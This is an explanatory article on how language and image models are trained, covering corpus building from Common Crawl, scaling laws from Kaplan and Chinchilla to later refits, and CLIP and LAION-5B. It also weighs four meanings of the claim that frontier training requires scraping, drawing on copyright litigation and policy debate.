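# Why AI developers use so much computing power and training data, and whether frontier training needs scraping

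## How models are trained, and four meanings of "scraping is necessary"

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train these models to predict text using trillions of words, largely copied by machine from public websites. This copying is usually called scraping. *The AI data scraping challenge*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy blog, defines scraping broadly enough to include any means of getting data from someone else's site.

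Developers have argued for years that they cannot build leading models without scraping. Authors, newspapers and privacy advocates disagree, some of them in court. Experiments can settle part of the dispute. The rest arises because people use "necessary" to mean several things, and telling those meanings apart takes some knowledge of how training works.

### Predicting the next token

Software first splits text into tokens, the units that a model processes and predicts. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several, so an English token averages about three quarters of a word. The model is a very long formula whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, start as random values. During training, the formula takes in a stretch of text and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software then compares those probabilities with the actual next token.

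OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in September against a group of book authors, uses "drink red wine with" as its example. A model might assign a 35% probability to "chicken" as the next word and 20% to "beef". If the text reads "Drink red wine with beef.", that sentence yields five predictions. The probabilities below are invented, apart from OpenAI's 20% for "beef".

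| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink | red | 2% | 3.91 |
| Drink red | wine | 60% | 0.51 |
| Drink red wine | with | 25% | 1.39 |
| Drink red wine with | beef | 20% | 1.61 |
| Drink red wine with beef | . | 50% | 0.69 |

The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. It is zero if that probability was 100%, and it grows as the probability shrinks. The average here is 1.62, about what a model would score by guessing among five equally likely tokens. After each comparison, the software adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. It then moves on to the next excerpt, and repeats this process millions of times.

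Better guesses about "beef" require some information about food. In OpenAI's harder example, the model has to supply the last line of a long judicial analysis, which OpenAI says suggests basic legal reasoning. Because a model could also score well by memorising its training text, developers hold some text back and measure the loss on that. Researchers normally use this figure when they compare the loss of two models.

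For each token, training takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make the prediction, and about four more operations per parameter to work out the correction. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. For 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that is about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A single chip doing a quadrillion operations a second would need about 190 years, so developers run many thousands of chips at once. To decide how far to raise N and D, developers use scaling laws, which are measured relationships between these two quantities and loss.

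All of this is pretraining, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may well add more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. They train it on dialogues, teach it which requests to refuse, and use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the software adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Most of the scraped text goes into pretraining, and most of the argument about scraping is about that stage.

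### From a web page to a corpus

A gardener's web page on pruning apple trees can reach a training corpus after a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, downloads it. Some developers run their own crawlers, as OpenAI does with GPTBot, but many start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that crawls the web and gives the results away. According to its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), Common Crawl collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains in two weeks that month. It had never visited about a third of the addresses before. Anyone may use the archives free of charge, even commercially, as *CORTEX* (2026) notes in describing a corpus made from them. But Common Crawl sets those terms without owning the pages, and the gardener still holds the copyright in the pruning advice.

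Most of what the crawler saves is code for menus, layout, adverts and tracking. A model trained on it would mainly produce more such code, so developers extract the main text. In the August archive, the raw pages take up 84.78 tebibytes in compressed form and the ready-extracted text only 5.84. Developers often ignore Common Crawl's own extraction and extract the text from the raw pages themselves, which *FLUX* (2026) justifies by the control it gives over the result. They disagree about which tool is best. *FLUX* rejects a popular extractor called Trafilatura because it is slow and keeps too few tokens, while *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, prefers it because it removes more menu text.

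Extraction scripts often drop an author's name or a page's title because it sits outside the block of text they keep, and news publishers are suing OpenAI over the loss of such information. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the news cases, OpenAI replies that its scripts are meant to find usable language and that any loss of bylines is incidental.

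Developers next remove duplicates. Common Crawl may have saved the pruning page in dozens of successive crawls, and other sites may have copied it. Exact copies are easy to find because identical texts produce identical digital fingerprints. To find near-copies, developers break each document into short overlapping runs of words and compare small samples of those runs. Some text also repeats across documents that are otherwise different. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) mentions a drop-down menu of month names that appeared 156,000 times in Common Crawl.

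*Olmo 3* (2025) documents a model with an openly published recipe, whose training data starts from 104 Common Crawl archives holding 252.6 billion documents. The Olmo team first removed duplicates, because varied text uses training tokens more efficiently and repeating a document more than a handful of times soon stops helping. But text that many sites have copied tends to be slightly better than average, so the team planned to repeat the best documents later. In its book-case memorandum, OpenAI gives another reason to remove duplicates: a model is most likely to memorise and reproduce repeated passages.

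Quality filtering then discards most of what is left. Simple rules catch spam and repetitive pages, and many developers then use models to grade documents. JoyAI-LLM Flash's developers adapted existing language models as graders and kept only the documents they rated highly. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) relies on Nemotron-CC, a corpus whose makers sorted the English text from 99 Common Crawl archives into five quality tiers. Excluding model-written text, the corpus supplies about 4.28 trillion tokens, roughly a fifth of what JoyAI-LLM Flash trained on. The rest has to come from other languages, code, books, private archives, model-written text, or repetition.

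The last step is mixing, and the proportions often change during training. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a rising share of science and code, and reports that in early trials, cutting general text abruptly made the model temporarily worse. The best public account for a leading commercial model is OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the company published for European regulators. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include Common Crawl, pages that GPTBot collected up to May 2026, material from partners, conversations of users who had not opted out, text that earlier GPT models wrote, and work by hired professionals. The summary does not give the share of each source.

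### Four claims

Someone who says that training frontier models, the most capable of their day, requires scraping may mean any of these:

1. Training needs text in quantities that only the web supplies.
2. Training needs text that developers use without a licence.
3. Training needs text whose owners have opted out, usually by telling crawlers to keep away in a file called robots.txt.
4. Training needs newly collected text, and archives that already exist will not do.

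Training could require the web without requiring unlicensed text, if enough of the web were free for anyone to reuse. Scraping can collect text under any licence: Wikipedia's articles carry an open licence, US federal documents are mostly in the public domain, and crawlers collect both. OpenAI lists patent repositories and legal and government resources among the sites that mattered most in its crawling for GPT-6 Astra. The corpora that researchers have since assembled from openly licensed text alone also depend heavily on scraping.

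A developer can also train on books without a training licence or a crawler, by buying printed copies and scanning them. Reese and Pardini (2025), in *AI and the Fair Use Defense*, report that authors suing Anthropic accused it of building its library partly from purchased hard copies. OpenAI downloaded books for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 from Library Genesis, a pirate library, but now argues in court that it could have got the same books from libraries or used-book sellers. If so, copying them from a website was convenient but not necessary, at least for books.

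Opting out of crawling doesn't always keep a publisher's text out of training data. A newspaper may block every crawler and still license its archive to a developer. An opt-out posted in 2024 also doesn't remove the copies that Common Crawl made in 2019, so whether developers respect an opt-out depends partly on whether they apply it to old archives as well as new crawls. OpenAI reports that for GPT-6 Astra, it took steps to apply opt-out signals to public web datasets where those signals were available.

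All four claims concern training. A chatbot may also fetch pages while it answers a question, and the law may treat that differently. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, made this distinction in a filing in the OpenAI litigation in October 2026. According to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the foundation thinks that the training was probably fair use, meaning copying that US law allows without permission, but that reproducing fetched pages in answers probably is not.

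### What OpenAI and its critics have actually argued

OpenAI made the best-known claim that developers have no alternative to using copyrighted data, in response to a UK House of Lords committee that had asked how models might be built without it. In *Written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024), dated December 2023 and published the following month, OpenAI wrote that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", because copyright covers nearly everything people express, including forum posts and scraps of code. It added that a model trained only on public-domain books and drawings more than a century old might be an interesting experiment but would not meet the needs of today's citizens.

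This claim is narrower than its reputation suggests. Copyrighted material includes licensed material, such as an openly licensed blog post or a news archive that OpenAI has paid for. The submission lists licensed data as one of the company's three main sources, alongside public internet data and material from users and trainers. It also highlights the ways websites can block GPTBot, which suggests that training can do without those sites. There is also a lot of recent, openly licensed text, a middle option between century-old books and the whole web that the answer doesn't mention.

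OpenAI has since come closer to the other claims. In a 2025 proposal for the US government's AI Action Plan, which Wccftech quotes, it complained that the European Union's rules "reduce the amount of training data through an opt-out regime", but it did not call the missing text indispensable. The 2026 book-case memorandum puts the quantity of training text at hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of tokens and describes the internet as a uniquely diverse source. It also argues that negotiating a licence for any single work would cost far more than the work adds, because each is a minute part of the whole. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, responds in a brief that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist (Copyright Alliance, 2026). OpenAI's practice fits its argument about licensing costs, as it writes in the GPT-6 Astra summary that it does not seek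 partnerships solely to get publicly available data.

Under US fair-use law, it can help a defendant if copying was "reasonably necessary" for a new purpose, which is a much weaker standard than "impossible otherwise". The judge in the authors' case against Anthropic reasoned that, since training reasonably needed so many works, using any one of them was about as reasonable as using any other. That can hold even if leaving out any particular book would make no noticeable difference. Judge Sidney Stein in New York is now considering the same question in the OpenAI cases. Sag, a law professor, reports that the US Department of Justice has urged Stein to treat training as fair use. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that 56 outside briefs had been filed by mid-November 2026 and that Stein had not yet ruled.

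The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, objects to the word "necessary". Sherman (2025) wrote *Scraping for Me, Not for Thee* for EPIC after OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had taken data from OpenAI without authorisation. He considered this hypocritical because OpenAI had scraped so much data itself. His larger complaint is that "necessary" properly describes what people need to survive or what is bound to happen, and language models are neither. Companies choose to build them, and to build them this way. He also objects to grouping general-purpose chatbots with systems such as those for cancer screening, which developers can build differently and which may be more needed.

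Sherman objects that calling scraping "necessary for building an LLM" takes the finished product for granted and skips the question of whether it justifies the harm to privacy, copyright and the climate. By the same logic, he writes, one could call it necessary to photograph every American, because nationwide facial recognition would not work otherwise. He also mentions the debate over whether language models have to be so large, but his argument does not depend on it. OpenAI told the Lords that developers must use copyrighted text if the public wants models like today's. Sherman disputes that condition, so experiments with training data could confirm all four claims without answering his objection.

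## GPT-3 and Chinchilla: why computing power and text grew together

The first of the four claims, that only the web supplies enough text, rests largely on experiments that OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published between 2020 and 2022. Both measured how loss falls as developers add parameters, text and computing power. OpenAI concluded that most extra computing power should go into larger models. DeepMind found that developers following this advice had trained the largest models on too little text. Within a few years, developers increased their training data from hundreds of billions of tokens to more than ten trillion.

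### From Reddit links to Common Crawl

OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 model, on web pages scraped from links that Reddit users had posted and other users had given at least three points. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that the dataset had 8 million pages, or 40 gigabytes of text, and the model had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI considered these pages better than Common Crawl's because people had already chosen them. GPT-2 beat specialised models on several tests built from news, Wikipedia and books, and OpenAI expected more compute and data to bring further gains.

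GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The Reddit corpus held only 19 billion tokens, even after OpenAI extended it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how the researchers turned to Common Crawl instead. They took 41 monthly crawls from 2016 to 2019, totalling 45 terabytes of compressed text, and kept the documents that most resembled a set of reference corpora. That left 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%.

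| Source of GPT-3's text | Passes over the source | Share of training | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 billion |
| Pages linked on Reddit | 2.9 | 22% | 19 billion |
| First book collection (Books1) | 1.9 | 8% | 12 billion |
| Common Crawl, filtered | 0.44 | 60% | 410 billion |
| Second book collection (Books2) | 0.43 | 8% | 55 billion |

OpenAI had about 500 billion tokens of text and trained GPT-3 on 300 billion. It repeated the sources it rated most highly and left more than half of the filtered Common Crawl text unused, so running out of text wasn't why it stopped training.

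### The 2020 scaling laws

The explanation lies in measurements that OpenAI had published a few months earlier. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of the Reddit corpus. When neither text nor compute was holding a model back, they found that

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

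where N₀ is a constant. Researchers call this kind of relationship a power law. Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by the same factor, here 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The factor is about 0.94 for doubling the text, and 0.97 for doubling the compute if the developer divides it well between model and text.

These returns are modest, since at about 3% per doubling, halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute. But the trends were very regular. They held over more than six orders of magnitude and hardly depended on how deep or wide the model was. A developer could therefore train small, cheap models and forecast what a large one would achieve before paying for it.

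Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide extra compute between model size and text. In their fits, the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D only as C^0.27. With a billion times the compute, a developer should make the model nearly four million times larger but use only about 270 times as much text. Brown and colleagues cite this analysis to explain why they trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. If those exponents had been right, the case for collecting the whole web would be weaker today, because even a thousand times GPT-3's compute would have called for only about 2 trillion tokens.

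Other developers took the same approach. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model with 530 billion parameters on 270 billion tokens.

### DeepMind's correction

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise at DeepMind with more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. One set of experiments fixed the compute at nine levels and varied the model size. For a given amount of compute, a small model can train on a lot of text but can't represent all the patterns in it, while a very large model uses up the compute after a little text. The loss is lowest at a size between these extremes, which is the best size for that compute. As compute rose, the best model size N grew as C^0.49 and the best number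 of training tokens D grew as C^0.51. A second method, which compared runs at many points along their training curves, gave an exponent of 0.50 for both.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run, and the small corrections at the end help reduce the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had scheduled their runs for a fixed length, about 130 billion tokens, and used losses from partway through. At 20 billion tokens, such a run still has a high learning rate, so its loss is worse than that of a run planned to finish there. This made training on less text look less effective than it is and skewed the estimate of how to divide compute. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also very small, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw the trend curve as models grew.

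The team then compared the two recommendations by training a model of each recommended size, using 10²¹ operations per model. The older law's model had about 4.7 billion parameters and the new law's had about 2.8 billion. The smaller model, which was trained on more text, finished with the lower loss.

The third method fitted a formula to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. Nobody can be sure whether a writer will follow "drink red wine with" with "beef" or "chicken", and no amount of training removes that uncertainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from a limited amount of training text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these penalties shrink. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026)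 points out that the formula treats every token as new to the model. The formula therefore doesn't cover heavy repetition.

To find the best use of a fixed amount of compute, take C = 6ND and substitute D = C/(6N). The loss then depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the second term but swells the third, because it leaves less compute for text. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when

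αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In words, the developer has divided the compute well when 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more text. If the text side of this equation is larger, the model is too big for its training corpus. Solving for N and D gives

N_best = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_best = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and N and D grow as the square root of compute. A hundred times the compute then calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

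This result means that developers need more text to make good use of more compute. By the first of the three methods, a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times what OpenAI had used, and one with a trillion parameters on 21.2 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that this was far more text than developers were using and called for more attention to collecting data, though they suspected that larger datasets would help only if the text was good.

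### Gopher, Chinchilla and an infinitely large model

DeepMind tested its prediction by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took about as much compute as training Gopher. The 6ND formula gives 5.9 × 10²³ operations for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher, and DeepMind, using a more detailed count, treats the two as equal.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Gopher, N^0.34 is about 7,800 and D^0.28 about 1,635, so

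L = 1.69 + 406.4/7,800 + 410.7/1,635 = 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from the text term. Multiplying each term by its exponent shows that 1% more text would have helped about four times as much as 1% more parameters. Chinchilla's parameter term is 0.083 and its text term is 0.163, which gives a loss of 1.937. That is 0.057 lower than Gopher's, so Chinchilla should give the right next token about 6% more probability, on a geometric average.

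Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every measure. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, though it did worse in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, a collection of varied text. Hoffmann and colleagues gave that result less weight because Chinchilla's training data, four times as large as Gopher's, may have included more of the test passages.

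Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in other ways. It had a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and a slightly different tokeniser and mixture of sources. In tests on smaller models, the changes to the optimiser and to numerical precision alone produced a clear improvement. Some of Chinchilla's lead may therefore not come from the extra text, although the hundreds of smaller runs also support training on more text.

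Chinchilla needed more text than Gopher, but DeepMind got it by using more of the corpus it had already assembled for Gopher, without a new crawl. Training on 1.4 trillion tokens took 1.24 passes over the main web collection, three-quarters of a pass over the books, a fifth of the news and an eighth of the code. This supports the claim that training needs a great deal of text, but not that developers have to collect new text for it.

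If N goes to infinity while D stays at Gopher's 300 billion tokens, the formula's parameter term vanishes and the loss is 1.69 + 0.251 = 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.937. By the published fit, then, no model trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla, however large it was. If the fit is right, text would be a hard limit even at the scale of 2022, and buying more chips could not make up for a shortage of it.

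### What the refit changed

That conclusion depends on a margin of less than 0.005, and it doesn't survive a closer look at the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from a chart in the original paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. They fitted the same formula again and got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

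Besiroglu and colleagues' version fits the recovered points much better, for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text term by about 13% for a corpus of 100 billion tokens. Their fitting software had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The early stop also explains the suspiciously precise exponents in the original paper. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

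| | Loss, published fit | Loss, refit | Refit: parameter term | Refit: text term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher: 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 1.993 | 2.000 | 0.050 | 0.132 |
| Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.937 | 1.974 | 0.081 | 0.075 |
| Infinitely large model, 300 billion tokens | 1.941 | 1.949 | 0 | 0.132 |

With the refit, the infinitely large model has a clearly lower predicted loss than Chinchilla. Its loss is also slightly lower with DeepMind's own constants, 1.914 against 1.921, if the rounding is undone. Under the refit, a finite model could match Chinchilla with only 300 billion tokens, but it would need about 2.2 trillion parameters and 6.7 times Chinchilla's training compute. A developer with enough chips could therefore have made up for a shortage of text at that scale.

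The central advice holds up better. Chinchilla still beats Gopher, and for Chinchilla's compute the refit gives an optimum of 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind chose. The refit also resolves an inconsistency in the original paper, where the published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter but the other two methods implied about 20. The refitted formula also implies about 20, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives that figure as the rule of thumb.

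There is still a minimum amount of text, though it is lower. The refit gives a loss of 1.893 for a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the scale Meta reached in 2024. An infinitely large model would need at least 1.4 trillion tokens to match that loss. So a developer can use more compute in place of text up to a point, but the minimum amount of text rises as the target loss falls.

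These estimates may not hold at the extremes. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, list an infinitely large model with limited data among the cases where the formula fails. The formula doesn't account for overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. They argue that an infinitely large model with finite training would perform no better than one that had learned nothing. If that's right, a 2.2-trillion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens might perform worse than the refit predicts, and the limit set by the amount of text would be tighter than the refit suggests.

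The constants also change with the corpus and the training method. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the formula to models of 14 million to 600 million parameters trained on a newer, heavily filtered corpus. Their α of 0.283 and β of 0.435 imply that N should grow as C^0.61 and D as C^0.39, about halfway back to Kaplan's advice. Their models are small and their uncertainty ranges are wide. But Besiroglu and colleagues mention an earlier finding by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that better text lowers the best number of tokens per parameter. Careful filtering may therefore reduce the amount of text a developer needs under the Chinchilla rule. Besiroglu and colleagues' own estimate is also uncertain, since their data are consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10²⁶ operations or more.

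Other formulas may replace Chinchilla's. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one that, on a large public set of training runs, had less than a third of Chinchilla's error when predicting the loss of larger models. But its error was only slightly lower, 2.32 against 2.46, for the most distant predictions, which are the ones a developer planning a record-sized run most needs.

### Overtraining

The Chinchilla rule minimises loss for a given amount of *training* compute. A company that serves a model to millions of people also has to pay to run it. Processing one token takes about 2N operations, so a model half the size costs about half as much to run.

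A developer can reduce the compute needed to run a model by training a smaller one on more text. According to the refit, a model with 35 billion parameters would need 3.65 trillion tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, 2.6 times as many as Chinchilla used, and 30% more training compute. But the smaller model would save 70 billion operations on every token it processes after training, so the savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. A popular chatbot would soon process that many, and every further token would add to the savings.

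Researchers call it overtraining when a model is trained on more text than the Chinchilla rule suggests, although the extra text does not make the model worse. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) notes that Meta's first LLaMA models followed this approach in 2023. The paper's own model, which has about 3 billion parameters, was then trained on 627 billion tokens, where the Chinchilla rule would have suggested 54 billion.

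*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports on 47 models trained with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. They were still improving at the top of that range, but the gains were smaller than predicted from runs with ordinary ratios. Model size also limits how much extra text can help. With 8 billion parameters, the refit's parameter term alone is 0.173, so no amount of text from the same corpus would bring such a model down to Chinchilla's loss.

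Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, is the best-known example. According to *AdditiveLLM* (2025), a paper that adapts one of the smaller Llama 3 models to predict faults in 3D printing, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and the largest version has 405 billion parameters. That is 37 tokens per parameter, somewhat above the rule of thumb but within the margin of error for a run of this size. The version with 8 billion parameters had nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times the rule of thumb.

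| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3, largest (2024) | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 37 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

Token counts have stayed high since then. In 2026, JoyAI-LLM Flash used 20.7 trillion training tokens, which would be enough for a model with a trillion parameters by the Chinchilla rule.

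Part of the demand for text comes from overtraining, which developers do to make models cheaper to run. A developer with less text could train a larger model to the same loss and accept higher running costs, at least within the range where the formula holds. Some of the text is therefore necessary only to keep running costs down, which is a weaker claim than the one OpenAI made to the House of Lords.

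### How fast training compute has grown

From GPT-3 in May 2020 to the largest Llama 3 model in July 2024, training compute rose about 116-fold, or a little more than threefold a year. The number of parameters rose only 2.3-fold, while the number of training tokens rose 50-fold. Balanced growth would have multiplied each by about 11, but the number of tokens grew faster because GPT-3 had been trained on far too little text for its size.

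This rate is calculated from two models made by different companies, and it stops in 2024. Developers of leading commercial models now seldom publish both N and D, so outsiders have to estimate. Qin and colleagues, writing in July 2026, still describe compute as growing exponentially, and faster than the supply of good text. The calculation also leaves out the compute developers use after pretraining, such as for reinforcement learning.

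If compute kept tripling every year and developers kept N and D in balance, their need for text would grow by about 73% a year, or nearly 16-fold in five years. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens would have to grow to more than 200 trillion. Developers could slow that growth by moving back towards larger models trained on fewer tokens per parameter, but those models would cost more to run.

### Why loss might follow a power law

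The scaling laws are measurements, and nobody has a settled explanation for them. One candidate, which Besiroglu and colleagues cite, is the "quantization model" of Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark, which supposes that a language model learns many separate facts and skills in order of how often they are useful. The model would learn basic grammar first, the capital of France fairly early, and the right month to prune an apple tree much later.

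Suppose the k-th most common item on the list has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α). Word frequencies follow a similar pattern. If each item takes up a fixed number of parameters, a model with N parameters has room for the n most common items, where n is proportional to N. The remaining loss comes from the rarer items, whose frequencies add up to something proportional to 1/n^α. This gives the parameter term of the Chinchilla formula, A/N^α.

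A similar argument gives the text term. If a model has to see an item a fixed number of times to learn it, then the rarest item it learns from D tokens has a frequency proportional to 1/D. The number of items learned then grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the remaining loss falls as 1/D^(α/(1+α)). With α = 0.34, learning twice as many items takes about 2.5 times as much text. This would explain why developers want so much of the web, because each new batch of pages mostly repeats items the model has already learned and contains few of the rare ones it hasn't.

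The theory predicts that β equals α/(1+α), which makes it smaller than α. DeepMind's published constants come close, with a predicted β of 0.25 and a measured β of 0.28. But the measured β is 0.37 in the refit and 0.44 in Qin and colleagues' fit, where the theory predicts 0.26 and 0.22. In both of these fits, and in Kaplan and colleagues' exponents, β is larger than α, which this simple version of the theory rules out.

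The theory's assumptions are also crude. Some facts and skills are harder to learn than others, some take far more parameters, and many depend on one another. The theory also treats their frequencies as fixed, but developers often change them by filtering, repeating and mixing sources. GPT-3's developers, for example, trained it on Wikipedia 3.4 times over and left most of Common Crawl unused. A model may learn rare facts and skills from a much smaller corpus if its developer can find the text that contains them and train on it more often.

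## CLIP and LAION-5B: why image models were built from the web

A language model can learn to predict the next token without anyone labelling the text, because the next token is already there. Photographs don't come with the names of what they show, so for most of the 2010s researchers paid people to label pictures before training a model to recognise them. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model called CLIP on 400 million images from the web, using their captions instead. The best-known image generators built on this approach.

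### From paid labels to free captions

ImageNet was the standard collection of labelled pictures. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how its makers took nouns from a lexical database and searched for each noun's synonyms on several image search engines. They repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to find more pictures. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform then voted on whether each picture matched the noun. Harder categories needed more votes. Five people might have to agree that a picture showed a Burmese cat, but far fewer that it showed a cat.

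The labels were about 99.7% accurate, but, according to ImageNet's website, the labelling effort was "quite expensive". The version that most researchers used had 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories. ImageNet's makers also scraped these photographs from the web, mostly from people who didn't know they were contributing to a dataset. Their constraint was the cost of checking the photographs.

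CLIP's corpus was about 312 times as large as ImageNet's standard training set. OpenAI didn't have to pay anyone to label it, because shops, newspapers and hobbyists had already described their pictures for their own readers. Captions can also include details beyond a category, such as a breed, a place or a style of painting. Many captions are vague or wrong, so OpenAI needed a training method that would work anyway.

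### One training step with three pairs

CLIP consists of two models trained together. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. The software treats each list as an arrow and compares the directions of two arrows using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose that a batch contains three photographs and their captions. The software compares every photograph with every caption, which gives nine similarities. These figures are invented:

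| | "Pruning an apple tree" | "Dog in the snow" | "Red bicycle for sale" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of an apple tree | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Photo of a dog | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Photo of a bicycle under a tree | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The correct pairs lie on the diagonal. To turn each photograph's three similarities into probabilities, the software multiplies them by a factor that the model learns, here 10, raises *e* to each result, and divides by the total for the row. For the bicycle photograph, the values before division are e² = 7.39 for its own caption, 7.39 for the apple-tree caption and 2.72 for the dog caption, so its own caption has a probability of 7.39/17.50, or 42%. The loss, as in text training, is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.86. The apple-tree and dog photographs have lower losses, 0.41 and 0.17, because their own captions have probabilities of 67%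 and 84%.

The software then works down each column to calculate the probability that each photograph belongs to that caption. The correct photographs get 67%, 79% and 47%. The six losses average 0.47, compared with 1.10 for guessing at random among three options. Finally, the software adjusts both models to raise the three similarities on the diagonal and lower the other six, such as the one between the bicycle photograph and the apple-tree caption.

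The task is easy with three pairs, but OpenAI used batches of 32,768, so the model may have to pick the caption for one dog photo from hundreds of captions about dogs. The objective sometimes penalizes a reasonable answer, since "Dog in the snow" may fit several photos in a batch that large. But across 400 million pairs, the useful corrections outweigh these mistakes.

After training, CLIP can sort pictures into categories that nobody trained it to recognise, which researchers call zero-shot classification. A user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a whippet", and CLIP picks the caption most similar to the picture. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, when the previous best zero-shot result was 11.5%. That matched a well-known earlier model that had trained on all of ImageNet's labelled pictures.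 Each web caption was much less useful for training than a paid label, but OpenAI could get hundreds of times as many captions.

### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI released CLIP but kept its training data private. LAION, a non-profit, set out to build a public substitute from Common Crawl. Schuhmann and colleagues searched the archived pages' code for image links that came with alt text, the description that a browser shows or reads aloud when a user can't see the picture. They downloaded the pictures from the original sites using about 300 small rented computers, each able to process 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, downloading 50 billion images would take roughly four to six months.

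The team discarded tiny images and texts of fewer than five characters, then used CLIP to measure how well each remaining picture matched its text. They dropped English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. With the invented figures above, they would keep the apple tree and the dog and drop the bicycle. The filtering removed about 90% of the 50 billion images. Of the remaining 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion had text in English, 2.26 billion had text in more than 100 other languages, and the rest had text in no clear language, such as product names.

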